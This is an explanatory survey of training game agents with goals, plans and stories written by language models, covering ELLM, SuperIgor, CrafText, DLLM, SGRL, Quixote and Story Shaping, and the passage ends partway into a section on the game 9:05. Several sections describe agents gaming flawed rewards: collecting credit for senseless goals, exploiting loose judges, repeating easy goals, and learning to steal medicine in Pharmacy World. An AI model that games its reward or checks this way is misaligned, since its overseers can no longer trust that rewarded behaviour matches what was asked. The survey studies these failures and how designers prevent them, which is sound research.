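# Training game agents from goals and stories written by language models

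## Game agents, rewards and specifications written by a language model

A game agent is a program that plays a video game by receiving some view of it and sending back moves. Most earlier agents learned by trying to raise the game's own score. Since about 2023, a line of research has instead used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, to write in ordinary words what the agent should do. A training procedure then rewards the agent for doing it, so no person has to spell out the behaviour. The language model often has only approximate information about the game's rules, so its text can be wrong, and much of the research is about handling these errors.

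### Learning from reward

In a small example game, a character stands on a grid of grass, trees and stone with nothing in its pack. It can collect wood when it is next to a tree. With enough wood it can place a table, and next to the table it can use more wood to make a wooden pickaxe. The game gives one point when the character makes the pickaxe and none before that.

At each step the agent receives an observation (the nearby squares and the contents of the pack) and chooses an action, such as moving left or collecting. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. The point for the pickaxe is a reward. Game reward comes from the game itself, while intrinsic reward is what the training method adds to game reward or substitutes for it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, so that actions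 that led to reward become more likely when the agent receives a similar observation.

The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now, and a point 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. Discounting makes the agent prefer quick routes, but it also makes distant rewards very small.

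Rare rewards cause a worse problem. An untrained agent presses keys mostly at random, and an attempt that ends without a point teaches it almost nothing about which presses were useful. Suppose the pickaxe needs six events in the right order and random play has a one-in-ten chance of producing each in time. The agent then scores a point in about one of every million attempts, and it still has to work out which of its several hundred actions mattered. Berseth (2026) measured the effect in *Agentick*, a benchmark of 37 small grid tasks, by training the same learner for 500,000 steps per task setting under each of two reward schemes. The learner scored 0.226 with frequent rewards for progress and 0.074 with rewards only at the end, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a hand-programmed solver.

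A designer can add the intermediate rewards by hand, such as a small reward for the wood and a slightly larger one for the table, but someone has to repeat this for every task and every game.

### Why text, and why a model writes it

Text is useful for specifying goals because a sentence can describe nearly any outcome, including ones the game doesn't score. A policy can also take the sentence as input alongside the observation. Such a goal-conditioned policy can perform many tasks, and may perform some it wasn't trained on.

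Writing the sentences and checking them both take work. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained an agent for commercial 3D games, most of which do not expose their internal state to outsiders. For one stage of that training, hired participants explored random game states and suggested tasks that an agent could complete from there, and staff wrote the tests of success for commercial games by hand. The team points out that open worlds lack the score that used to determine what an agent should aim for and whether it was getting closer.

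A language model can supply at least a first answer to both. It was trained on a great deal of writing about games and the world, so it can guess that a pickaxe needs wood and that a cow is food, even in a game with no written instructions. It can also keep producing tasks after the list written by people runs out.

The specification is the text that describes what the agent should do, and the writer model is the language model that produces it. In the pickaxe game, a specification could be a goal, a plan or a story. A goal names only an outcome, such as "make a wooden pickaxe", while a plan gives the steps. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) presents SuperIgor, a system that trains an agent on plans that a language model writes and later revises. Its prompt includes a worked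 example for this task: gather wood twice, make a table, gather wood twice more, make the pickaxe. A story for the same game might run: "Mara woke in the meadow with empty hands. She cut wood all morning, never straying far from the trees, and by dusk she had built a bench and shaped a pickaxe on it." Unlike the goal and the plan, the story includes a manner of playing (stay near the trees), but the reader has to work out which sentences are instructions and which are only description.

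### Two places where error enters

A judge, which is a program or model, decides whether the agent's behaviour satisfied the specification and gives the reward. For example, the writer model produces the goal "make a wooden pickaxe", the agent plays for a while, the judge gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on what happened, and the learning algorithm updates the policy accordingly. Over many rounds, the policy comes to produce whatever behaviour the judge rewards.

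Judges differ in the information they use. Some are short programs that read the game's internal state, which is reliable where the game gives access to it. Others read messages off the screen, or use a second language model to compare the specification with a description of events. That description must first come from a captioner, a component that puts the game's state or its latest change into words. People can judge too, but the SIMA Team's human raters did not always agree, so the team collected five ratings for each video.

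The text a language model writes can contain errors. If a table in the pickaxe game requires more wood than two rounds of gathering provide, the SuperIgor example plan stalls at its third step, and an agent that follows it never gets a pickaxe. If the model adds "sharpen the blade on a whetstone" and the game has no whetstones, the agent has a goal it cannot achieve. To check how often models make such mistakes, Volovikova and colleagues annotated about 50 instructions by hand, identified 23 distinct skills, and compared the models' lists with their own. A Qwen model missed two of the skills and added one that did not belong, while Microsoft's Phi-4 missed eight and added six.

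The judge can also introduce errors. A false positive reward is a reward given for behaviour that did not satisfy the specification, and a false negative reward is the absence of a reward for behaviour that did. For example, suppose an agent places a workbench, as the specification requires, but the captioner describes this as "placed a table". A judge that checks for matching words will then give the agent no reward.

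False positives can also arise without a misread screen. In the game that Volovikova and colleagues used, making a furnace requires a wooden pickaxe and some stone, which other tasks also need. An agent can therefore learn a single routine of making everything within reach, and collect reward for many instructions without connecting its behaviour to any of them. To prevent this, the researchers count an attempt as a success only if the agent meets every stated goal and triggers no extraneous achievement. The SIMA Team similarly tightened its screen-reading tests. For some tasks, a success message now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, where a first detection used to be enough, so agents that stop once the job is done are more likely to pass.

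### The games

Text games are the simplest setting for this research. The observation is a paragraph describing a room, and the action is a typed command such as "open the chest". Since the game already produces text, it needs little captioning. TextWorld is a widely used collection of text adventures for studying how agents connect language to action.

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new map for every episode, and the pickaxe game above is a cut-down version of it. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights off creatures. Craftax is a faster and larger version of Crafter. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) adds 3,924 instructions to Craftax, which cover in-game achievements, building shapes, placing objects relative to landmarks, and obeying conditions such as "only after collecting two stones". GPT-4 worded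 the instructions, and a person who knew the game wrote the functions that check whether the agent has followed them. Although CrafText calls the relevant function at every step, a single older graphics processor (a Tesla V100) runs about 9,100 steps a second across 1,024 parallel copies of the game. Speeds like this make trial and error practical. The benchmark also shows the rare-reward problem clearly. Agents succeeded on 90% of attempts at tasks involving trees, but on only 1 or 2% at tasks involving coal or iron, which are harder to find and need tools.

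Commercial 3D games are much more complex. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the player builds a village and assigns its inhabitants to farm, cut wood or guard the walls. The game entered early access only in June 2024, and the SIMA Team kept it out of the agent's main training to test the agent in an unfamiliar world. The agent sees the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse.

### Train an agent, or let the model play?

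A language model that can write a plan for a game might also be able to play it. If it can, the training procedure, the judge and their errors seem unnecessary. The strongest demonstration so far came in October 2026. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The instructions contained no strategy. The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

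Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that provides a character's surroundings as data and carries out commands such as walking to a point or digging a block. The agents never saw the screen or pressed a key. One agent located the underground stronghold that holds the final portal by throwing two of the game's guiding objects from different places, recording their flight every 50 milliseconds and computing where the two lines crossed. Its estimate was off by 43 metres. The final island took the team nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed them 69 times there. One agent worked out only about 21 hours into the run that crystals on the surrounding pillars kept restoring the dragon's health.

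Faldor and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their result. They describe a single run on Easy difficulty, so nobody knows how often the set-up would succeed. Mineflayer reveals blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and a plugin plans walking routes. The model had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer before it started. Two community projects have also reported dragon kills by language-model agents, one of them with a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, so the result is probably not a fluke, though it comes from a game that people have written about extensively online.

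Other comparisons had the opposite result. Volovikova and colleagues compared their trained SuperIgor agent with models that simply received the instruction and chose actions in CrafText, a Crafter-like world. Scores are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Single goals | Combined goals |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIgor, trained | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 0.22 | 0.03 |
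| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The exact size of these gaps is unreliable. The trained agent in the table had completed one training cycle, and in the same paper's main experiments an agent at that stage reached only about 0.34 on single goals and 0.07 on combined ones, rising to 0.44 and 0.21 after a second cycle. With the lower figures, the early lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 on combined goals nearly disappears. The trained agent had also practised on these instructions, while the prompted models had not. For this reason, the CrafText researchers accept only one of their own splits as a fair test, the one with combinations of achievements that no agent has met before. On that split, the best trained agent scored 0.43 and the prompted models scored 0.06 to 0.09. Those were fairly small open models with little prompt tuning, and the researchers expected better prompts to help them considerably.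 The direction of the result therefore looks solid for the models tested, but the margin for a current frontier model is unknown.

The SIMA Team ran a similar check in 3D games. Its agent is a Gemini Flash-Lite model trained further on human gameplay and then on reward. Without that training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably do better.

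### What separates the settings

The Minecraft agents could issue a command such as "mine every iron ore within 16 blocks" and let a library handle the movement. An agent in CrafText has to choose every step, and the SIMA agent has to find the ore in a picture and move a mouse towards it. Prompted models tend to do badly at this kind of low-level control. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that the best prompted model succeeded on an average of 49.3% of tasks in a set of Game Boy games. Models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk up to an object and interact with it.

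Letting a model write code helps, but it does not guarantee good play. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), thirteen models wrote self-contained controllers for 16 games and averaged a joint score of 0.155. The Minecraft team had Mineflayer, a mature library for a famous game, but most games have nothing like it.

Some studies remove the effect of speed on scores. *From Watching to Playing* (2026), for example, pauses the game while its prompted baseline chooses an action, so the scores reflect the quality of its decisions rather than its reaction time. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) instead measures the effect by running the same 100 minigames at different speeds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them live, 57% when the clock ran 64 times slower, and 75% when the game stopped to wait for each action. More reasoning barely helped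 in live play because it used up the time available to act. Astra's live score rose to 31% when the researchers let it write code, which it used to create scripts that monitored the screen and clicked. One of the researchers, who was new to the games, passed 9 of 20 sampled tasks.

Slowness cannot explain all the failures, since Astra still failed a quarter of the minigames with the clock stopped, and CrafText advances only when the agent acts. Long chains of small moves seem to be difficult in themselves. However, prompting and training scored similarly on Berseth's turn-based grid tasks, with 0.309 for a prompted GPT-5 mini and 0.287 for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. A small language model trained on examples from the hand-programmed solvers scored highest, at 0.447. Berseth did not match the approaches for compute, and reinforcement learning needed a separate policy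 for each of 148 combinations of task and difficulty.

The two options differ most in cost per step. The Minecraft victory took roughly 24,000 model calls and about $520 at introductory list prices, or about 2 cents a call, and each player made a call only about every 16 seconds. A minigame attempt by Astra at its highest reasoning setting cost $4.50 and lasted 7.2 minutes. This is cheap for one long adventure, but far too slow and expensive for a character that must react many times a second in thousands of copies of a game. The SIMA Team chose the small Flash-Lite model for its agent to reduce delay, even though Pro reasons better.

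A trained policy, by contrast, needs a lot of compute at the start and very little per move afterwards. SuperIgor's policy took about 120 hours on one A100 graphics processor to practise for five billion steps. Five billion model calls at the Minecraft run's price would cost over $100 million. A prompted model would never need that much practice, so this comparison is weak evidence of which option reaches a given skill more cheaply. It does show why designers who decide to train a policy have the large model write the specification beforehand rather than call it for each move. Generating the first plans for SuperIgor's whole instruction set took one to two GPU-hours.

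## Rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests

The simplest specification is a short goal such as "chop tree". If a language model can suggest goals that suit the agent's current situation, training can reward the agent for reaching them, and the agent no longer has to wait for the game's rare points. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first complete method of this kind, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs).

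Rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests is meant as an alternative to novelty-seeking methods, which reward it for reaching situations it has rarely met. Novelty is easy to compute in any game, but much of it is useless. For example, an agent in a house could keep finding new arrangements of the furniture forever. Goals from a language model should tend to be things a person might bother to do.

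### The recipe, step by step

ELLM runs through the same cycle at every step of play.

1. A captioner describes the state. In Crafter, it fills a template with the visible objects, the object in front of the character, the contents of the pack and any low health reading.
2. The writer model (OpenAI's Codex) receives this description, a list of permitted verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?". It returns a list of goals.
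3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. The policy picks an action and the game carries it out.
5. A second captioner describes what just happened, for example "eat cow".
6. A small language model converts this caption and each goal into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
7. The judge compares the caption's embedding with each goal's. If the best match passes a threshold, the agent receives the similarity itself as its reward.

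In symbols, let c be the caption, g₁ to gₖ the remaining goals, E the embedding and T the threshold. The similarity of the caption to goal i is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

sᵢ = E(c) · E(gᵢ) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(gᵢ)‖)

The reward is the largest sᵢ if it exceeds T, and 0 otherwise. Two texts with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

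In an example step with invented numbers, the character faces a tree and a cow stands nearby. Codex suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "eat cow", and the program deletes "attack cow" because the agent did that earlier. The agent chops the tree, and the captioner produces "You cut wood from the tree", which has a similarity of 0.74 to "chop tree" and 0.22 to "eat cow". With T = 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.74, and "chop tree" earns no further reward until the next episode. If the agent had cut the grass instead, and "You cut the grass" had a similarity of 0.56 to "chop tree", the agent would have received a false positive reward of 0.56 for a goal it did not reach.

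The method fails without the deletion in step 3. When Du and colleagues rewarded the agent repeatedly for the same goal, it settled on a few easy goals and stopped exploring.

### Suggestions or yes/no questions

Codex could suggest any goal in Crafter. The alternative is to list the possible goals in advance and ask the model about each one, accepting a goal when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". This keeps strange goals out, but it only works where someone can write the list.

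Du and colleagues used yes/no questions in Housekeep, a simulated house in which a robot must return misplaced objects to sensible places. They asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, about every pairing of an object with a place to put it. In the four rooms they tested, the model accepted 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of the correct pairings, and rejected 93.8%, 90.1%, 94.0% and 87.6% of the wrong ones. Since each object has only a few correct places, each wrong "no" does a lot of harm. Agents did much better in the first two rooms, where the model accepted more of the correct pairings. A few of the apparent mistakes were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living room table, which the game's crowdsourced answer key does not list as correct.

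### Showing the goal or only paying for it

A designer also has to decide whether the policy receives the goals as input. ELLM uses the same reward either way. A goal-conditioned policy has to learn what the words mean, which takes time, but afterwards a person can direct it with new goals.

During training in Crafter, Du and colleagues found no significant advantage in showing the agent its goals. They suggest that the agent could infer them from the scene, since a tree in view usually means that chopping it will be rewarded. Showing the goals helped later, when the researchers set the agent specific tasks and supplied the sequence of goals leading to each. In Housekeep, performance dropped when the researchers switched the goals shown to the agent to the correct placements. ELLM encodes all current goals as one string of text, so a change to any goal alters the whole input.

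In other designs, the policy needs to know the goal. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design for Craftax that selects one goal for each episode, passes its text to the policy through a fixed encoder, and gives a reward of 1 when the policy achieves it. There is no reward for progress towards the goal or for any other achievement. The same view of a tree and a cow can then call for different actions in different episodes, so a policy without the goal would have to guess.

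### What the agent learned in Crafter

Du and colleagues changed Crafter before testing in it. The original game has one "do" action that attacks, eats, chops or drinks depending on what the character faces. They replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones such as "drink furnace". They also made the character's attacks stronger and cut the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one, but undoing these two changes did not alter the ranking of the methods.

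The agents trained without any game reward. ELLM reached about 6 different achievements per episode, while the novelty-seeking methods all stayed below 3. An oracle agent, which received every sensible goal for its situation and had an exact judge, reached about 9.

One of those weaker methods also had an exact judge, but it rewarded every verb-noun combination the agent tried in front of the matching object, whether or not the combination made sense. The gap between it and the oracle measures how much it helps to know which goals are sensible. That knowledge helped a lot here, partly because the researchers had filled the action space with nonsensical actions. In later tests on unmodified games, similarity rewards did not beat novelty-seeking.

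### Which goals were suggested and which ones paid

Du and colleagues sorted the goals that Codex suggested, and the goals that earned reward, into four groups. The original prompt's two examples contained seven actions in total, and these accounted for 6 of the 10 good goals that ever earned the agent a reward, so Codex may have taken many of its good goals from the examples. Du and colleagues then repeated the audit with a new prompt that had written instructions and an example list of only two goals.

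| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, new prompt | Rewarded, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Senseless | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Out of context | make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible | place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The agent never earned reward for impossible goals, because it could not reach them, and almost never for goals that did not fit the current situation. The game filters out both kinds without any extra check. It does not filter out senseless goals that the agent can carry out, and their share of the reward was about twice their share of the suggestions.

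They passed because the judge counted a goal as reached if the agent tried the named action in front of the named object. Standing at a patch of grass and choosing "mine grass" was enough, and even hitting stone without a pickaxe could earn a reward. A judge that required some change in the game would probably have withheld much of this reward.

The automatic filtering also depends on rewarding the agent for reaching any goal on the list. An impossible goal then only takes up one place there. In the Craftax design with one goal per episode, an impossible goal could use up all 4,096 steps that an episode allows. This is why some later systems remove infeasible goals before training on them.

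The agent did about as well with the new prompt, even though more than half its rewards were for senseless goals. The share of good suggestions is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent learns. One plausible reason is that "mine grass" takes a single action and earns a reward only once per episode, so the agent spends little time on it.

### The missing pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and this omission did more damage than its senseless suggestions. In Crafter the character needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, which leads to better tools and then to iron and diamonds. ELLM rewards only suggested goals, so an agent that made the pickaxe by luck would have earned nothing for it and had no reason to make it again, however long it trained.

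Du and colleagues used the trained agents for seven new tasks. They trained a fresh agent for each task and let the ELLM policy choose half of its exploratory moves. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven, though results varied widely between runs. For mining stone, every method failed when the reward came only at the end, so the researchers had to add a reward for each step on the way.

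Proposed remedies include mixing in a novelty reward, telling the language model what the agent has achieved so far, and putting facts about the game into the prompt. The last is the easiest, and later systems for Crafter rely on it heavily, but it weakens the claim that the language model supplies the knowledge.

### When the captions are wrong

In the main Crafter experiments, the second captioner used the name of the action as its caption, so a caption could match a goal word for word. Most games don't provide action names that can be used this way, so Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones, with sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood". Because the wording varied more, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

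The new judge missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. It also often rewarded achievements that had not happened, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". For instance, chopping a tree usually triggered the reward for chopping grass.

ELLM's performance dropped but stayed fairly good over three runs. However, the researchers applied the captioner only to steps where an action had succeeded. This made the test easier, because the judge could mistake one successful action for another but never had to distinguish success from failure.

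### Asking the writer model less often

ELLM queries a language model for goals at every step. Du and colleagues estimate that a run of five million steps would include 27 hours of waiting for answers and cost thousands of dollars if they did not store and reuse the answers. Reuse works in Crafter because the captions list the kinds of object in view but not how many there are, so the same captions recur often.

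In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) moved the request for goals to the start of the episode. They worked in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles with keys, locked doors and obstacles. The writer model receives the whole map and returns an ordered list of subgoals, such as picking up the key, opening the door and fetching the ball. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it and receives each subgoal after completing the previous one.

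Reaching a subgoal adds α(1 − t/t_max) to the game reward, where t is the number of steps the agent took, t_max is the episode's limit and α is 0.2. If an agent needs 60 steps to get the key and the limit is 300, it earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The small α keeps the subgoal rewards from outweighing the reward for solving the puzzle, which matters when some subgoals are wrong.

Even one request per episode is too slow over hundreds of thousands of episodes, so the researchers replaced the writer model with a faster surrogate during training. They collected the writer model's subgoals for 1,000 levels of each puzzle and measured how often these differed from the correct ones. In training, the surrogate takes the correct subgoals for a level and swaps in wrong ones at the measured rate. The 2024 version did this for subgoals given as positions or objects, but for subgoals given as text it reused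 the writer model's answers on the 1,000 levels.

This makes training very fast, but the surrogate needs the correct subgoals for every level. These are easy to get in MiniGrid, where a program can work out the solution from the map. In a game with no such program, the surrogate would have no correct subgoals to add errors to. The experiments are best read as a test of how well agents learn from a teacher with a realistic error rate.

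Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser (2025) tested three open models in *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The best overall, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, named the right object in 98% of subgoals in one key puzzle but only 49% in the hardest maze. In that maze, it did not get the full list of subgoals right for any of 1,000 levels. Agents guided by the surrogate at Llama's error rates still needed 90 to 99% fewer steps than agents trained with AMIGo and L-AMIGo, two older methods in which a teacher network learns from scratch to propose goals. In several puzzles, the older methods had not succeeded after a billion steps. Part of this gap must come from the correct solutions built into the surrogate, which the older methods did not have.

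In the larger key puzzle, higher accuracy again did not mean faster learning. DeepSeek's model named the right object 76% of the time and Qwen's 96%, but agents learned fastest with DeepSeek's error rate. The researchers suspect that the wrong subgoals from DeepSeek's model were often closer to the agent, so the agent got easy early rewards for following instructions.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also separated the effects of rewarding agents for reaching subgoals and showing them the subgoals. When agents saw the subgoals but got no reward for reaching them, they failed in the four puzzles with long waits between rewards and succeeded in the two short ones. When they got the reward without seeing the subgoals, they still learned, and also showing them the subgoals made learning only about 12 to 20% faster in the two puzzles for which the paper gives figures. This agrees with the ELLM result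 in Crafter. Keeping the subgoals hidden also has a practical benefit, since the policy can then play without the language model once training ends.

A policy that will receive subgoals from a real model after training should train on flawed ones. Agents trained only with perfect position subgoals succeeded in 73% of episodes when Llama supplied the subgoals, while agents trained with simulated Llama errors succeeded in 98%. With DeepSeek, which makes more position errors, the figures were 55% and almost 100%.

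### Paying for goals in imagined play

Other work keeps ELLM's similarity check but applies it inside a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. The agent can practise on imagined sequences, so it needs less real play. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) introduced DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models). Its world model predicts the caption embedding of each imagined step, along with the image and the game reward.

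In Crafter, GPT-4 suggests five goals every ten steps of real play. The agent then imagines 15 steps ahead, and earns a reward when a predicted caption comes close enough to a goal. For imagined step t, the reward is

rₜ = α Σₖ wₖₜ iₖ

where wₖₜ is the cosine similarity to goal k, and iₖ is how much that goal is currently worth. Each goal counts only at the first step where its similarity exceeds 0.5. The agent adds this to the game reward, so unlike the original ELLM agent it can still learn to make a pickaxe that nobody suggested.

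The value iₖ comes from a novelty method called random network distillation. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each goal into numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar goals and shrinks as it trains on them. It trains on the goals stored with the agent's experience, so a goal loses value as the writer model keeps suggesting it, even if the agent never reaches it.

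Crafter results usually include a reward and a score. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward as 1 for each new achievement, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. The score combines the success rates of all 22 achievements in a way that favours rare ones, so raising one achievement's success rate from 1% to 3% adds as much as raising another's from 49% to 99%.

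After a million steps, DLLM scored 26.4. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 21.8, and DreamerV3, the world-model agent whose settings DLLM borrows, scored 14.5. DLLM and the best earlier method earned nearly the same reward (12.4 and 12.6), so DLLM's higher score comes from reaching rare achievements more often. In a Minecraft task with 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, DLLM earned 10.0 after 100 million steps, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3.

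Liu and colleagues then changed one part of DLLM at a time and measured the Crafter score again.

| Version of DLLM | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 26.4 |
| Goal rewards half as large | 23.9 |
| Goal rewards twice as large | 20.3 |
| Goals written without knowing the agent's situation | 19.2 |
| Same goal can pay repeatedly in one imagined sequence | 17.1 |
| Goals never lose value | 14.3 |

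The agent still did much better than DreamerV3 when its goals were written blindly. It lost that entire advantage when the reward for each goal never decreased, because it kept collecting rewards for skills it already had. In this game, at least, the rules for giving rewards mattered more than how well the goals fit.

An audit of the suggestions is consistent with this. GPT-4 suggested out-of-context goals more often than GPT-3.5 (38.8% against 20.6%), but more of its goals were both possible at that moment and new in the episode (38.2% against 17.4%). A useful new goal can teach the agent a skill, and an out-of-context one does little harm. Agents scored 26.4 with GPT-4 and 24.4 with GPT-3.5. This gap is slightly larger than the standard deviations between runs (1.3 and 1.8), and it agrees with the result from ELLM's second prompt.

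### Steering with goals instead of paying for them

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) dropped the similarity reward in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, SGRL, a DeepSeek model writes a Python function once, before training. The function takes a description of the state and returns three goals with priority weights, so choosing goals needs no further calls to the language model. Every two million steps, the language model adjusts the weights based on what the agent has achieved.

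The policy receives the goals as input, and a mask blocks unrelated actions. For "mine iron", for example, the mask allows only the four movements and the general "do" action. The agent learns from the game reward alone, so a bad goal can waste its time but cannot add reward for the wrong behaviour. To limit the waste, the mask starts fully relaxed, becomes strict by 40% of the way through training, and relaxes again until it disappears at 80%.

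The prompt lists Crafter's achievements and the materials for every tool, so it avoids the missing-pickaxe problem by giving the model the answer. The researchers compared SGRL with their own reruns of ELLM and of AdaRefiner, which uses feedback from the agent to improve its prompts. They also ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses no language model. All four played Craftax-Classic, a fast copy of Crafter, for five million steps.

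| Method | Score | Reward | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 12.3 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 12.2 | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13,530 |

SGRL collected its first diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the others had found one by the end. In a longer run of ten million steps, it scored 43.9. Removing the priority weights cut this to 35.3, and removing the mask cut it to 40.0. Keeping the mask strict throughout gave 38.5, worse than using no mask, although this version had been slightly ahead of the full method at five million steps.

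In a rerun on Crafter, ELLM earned a reward of 12.2, about double the 6.0 that Liu and colleagues list for it. The lower number matches the original experiments, which had 260 actions and no game reward. The rerun used a newer language model to suggest goals and a different learning algorithm. Comparisons that use the old figure therefore greatly understate what ELLM can achieve. But even in the rerun, its lead over PPO is smaller than the variation between PPO's runs.

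The table also compares the methods after equal numbers of steps, although they run at very different speeds. At the listed speeds, five million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes and ELLM more than 15 hours. PPO could take about seven times as many steps in the time SGRL needs, but Qi and colleagues do not report how well PPO would do with the extra steps.

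## Shaping an agent's behaviour with a story

A goal specifies an outcome, but an agent can often reach it in several ways. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, uses a small grid game called Pharmacy World, in which a character has to bring medicine home. The character can get a prescription, withdraw money and buy the medicine, or it can pick the medicine up and leave without paying. Stealing takes fewer steps, so an agent rewarded only for getting home with the medicine will tend to learn to steal.

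The designer could add a penalty for theft, but would also have to think of every other shortcut. A story about an ordinary trip to the pharmacy already includes the steps people expect. It leaves out steps any reader would know, such as walking to the door, but the agent can work those out by trial and error.

### Early work with many human stories

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech suggested that an agent could learn a culture's unstated values from its stories. Their system, Quixote, turned a collection of stories into rewards. Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested it on a simulated bank robbery, using 60 accounts that crowd workers had written in simple sentences.

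Quixote groups sentences that describe the same event, works out the orders in which events can happen, and arranges the possible plots as a tree. The agent earns a reward for any action that takes it to the next event on a branch, and loses a point for any other action. The tree also records the agent's place in the plot, so the agent can't earn endless reward by repeating an event, such as entering the bank.

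Simpler rewards produced odd robberies. The agent controlled all the characters. When it was rewarded for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested the robber before he took anything. When it was rewarded for the robber leaving with the money, he emptied the cash register and left without interacting with anyone. When the reward was based on the stories, with a person matching story events to the game's 97 actions, the agent acted out one of the plots in the collection.

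Automatic matching was less reliable. Quixote compared the wording of each event with the label of each action and accepted pairs above a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the robbery was still sensible. At 0.6, showing the gun to the teller matched several unrelated events, including "John sees Sally", so the agent earned reward for it at many points in the plot.

Harrison and colleagues wrote 213 stories themselves for Pharmacy World and asked people to compare replays of different agents. Viewers found the Quixote agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent that earned a reward only for bringing the medicine home, and less humanlike in 20. Quixote won 14 comparisons, lost 42 and tied 35 against an agent that copied the behaviour of human players. When its first attempt to get a prescription failed, the Quixote agent went to the bank before trying again elsewhere,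 whereas the human players finished one errand before starting the next.

### From one story to a reward

Collecting dozens of stories for every task is a lot of work. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) needs only one story, which a language model can write. It represents the story and the game each as a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form (subject, relation, object).

1. Before training, a language-processing model finds who did what, to what and where in each sentence of the story. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes the triples (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen).
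2. During play, the agent builds its own graph of the game world. A question-answering model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?".
3. Whenever a new triple enters the agent's graph, the judge checks whether the story's graph contains an identical one. Each match earns a fixed reward.
4. The agent earns a separate exploration reward for facts that its graph has never contained before.

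The story reward at each step is r_story = nρ, where n is the number of new matching triples and ρ is the reward for one match. The agent learns from the combined reward

r′ = r + α r_story + β r_explore

where r is the game reward, and α and β set the weights of the two additions. A triple that is already in the agent's graph earns nothing, so the agent can't collect reward by staying in the kitchen.

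The story's graph does not record the order of events. It also keeps only what happens, so it loses much of what the story conveys about how the character acts. The pickaxe story about Mara would yield triples for cutting wood and building a bench, but none for staying near the trees, because staying there is about what she avoids. In practice, what this method teaches about how to act is mostly a set of optional things to do on the way.

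### A morning in 9:05

The text game *9:05*, by Adam Cadre, opens with a man waking up to a ringing phone. In the version that Peng and colleagues used, the agent wins by getting to work. It can leave at once or wash, dress and eat first, and the result is the same.

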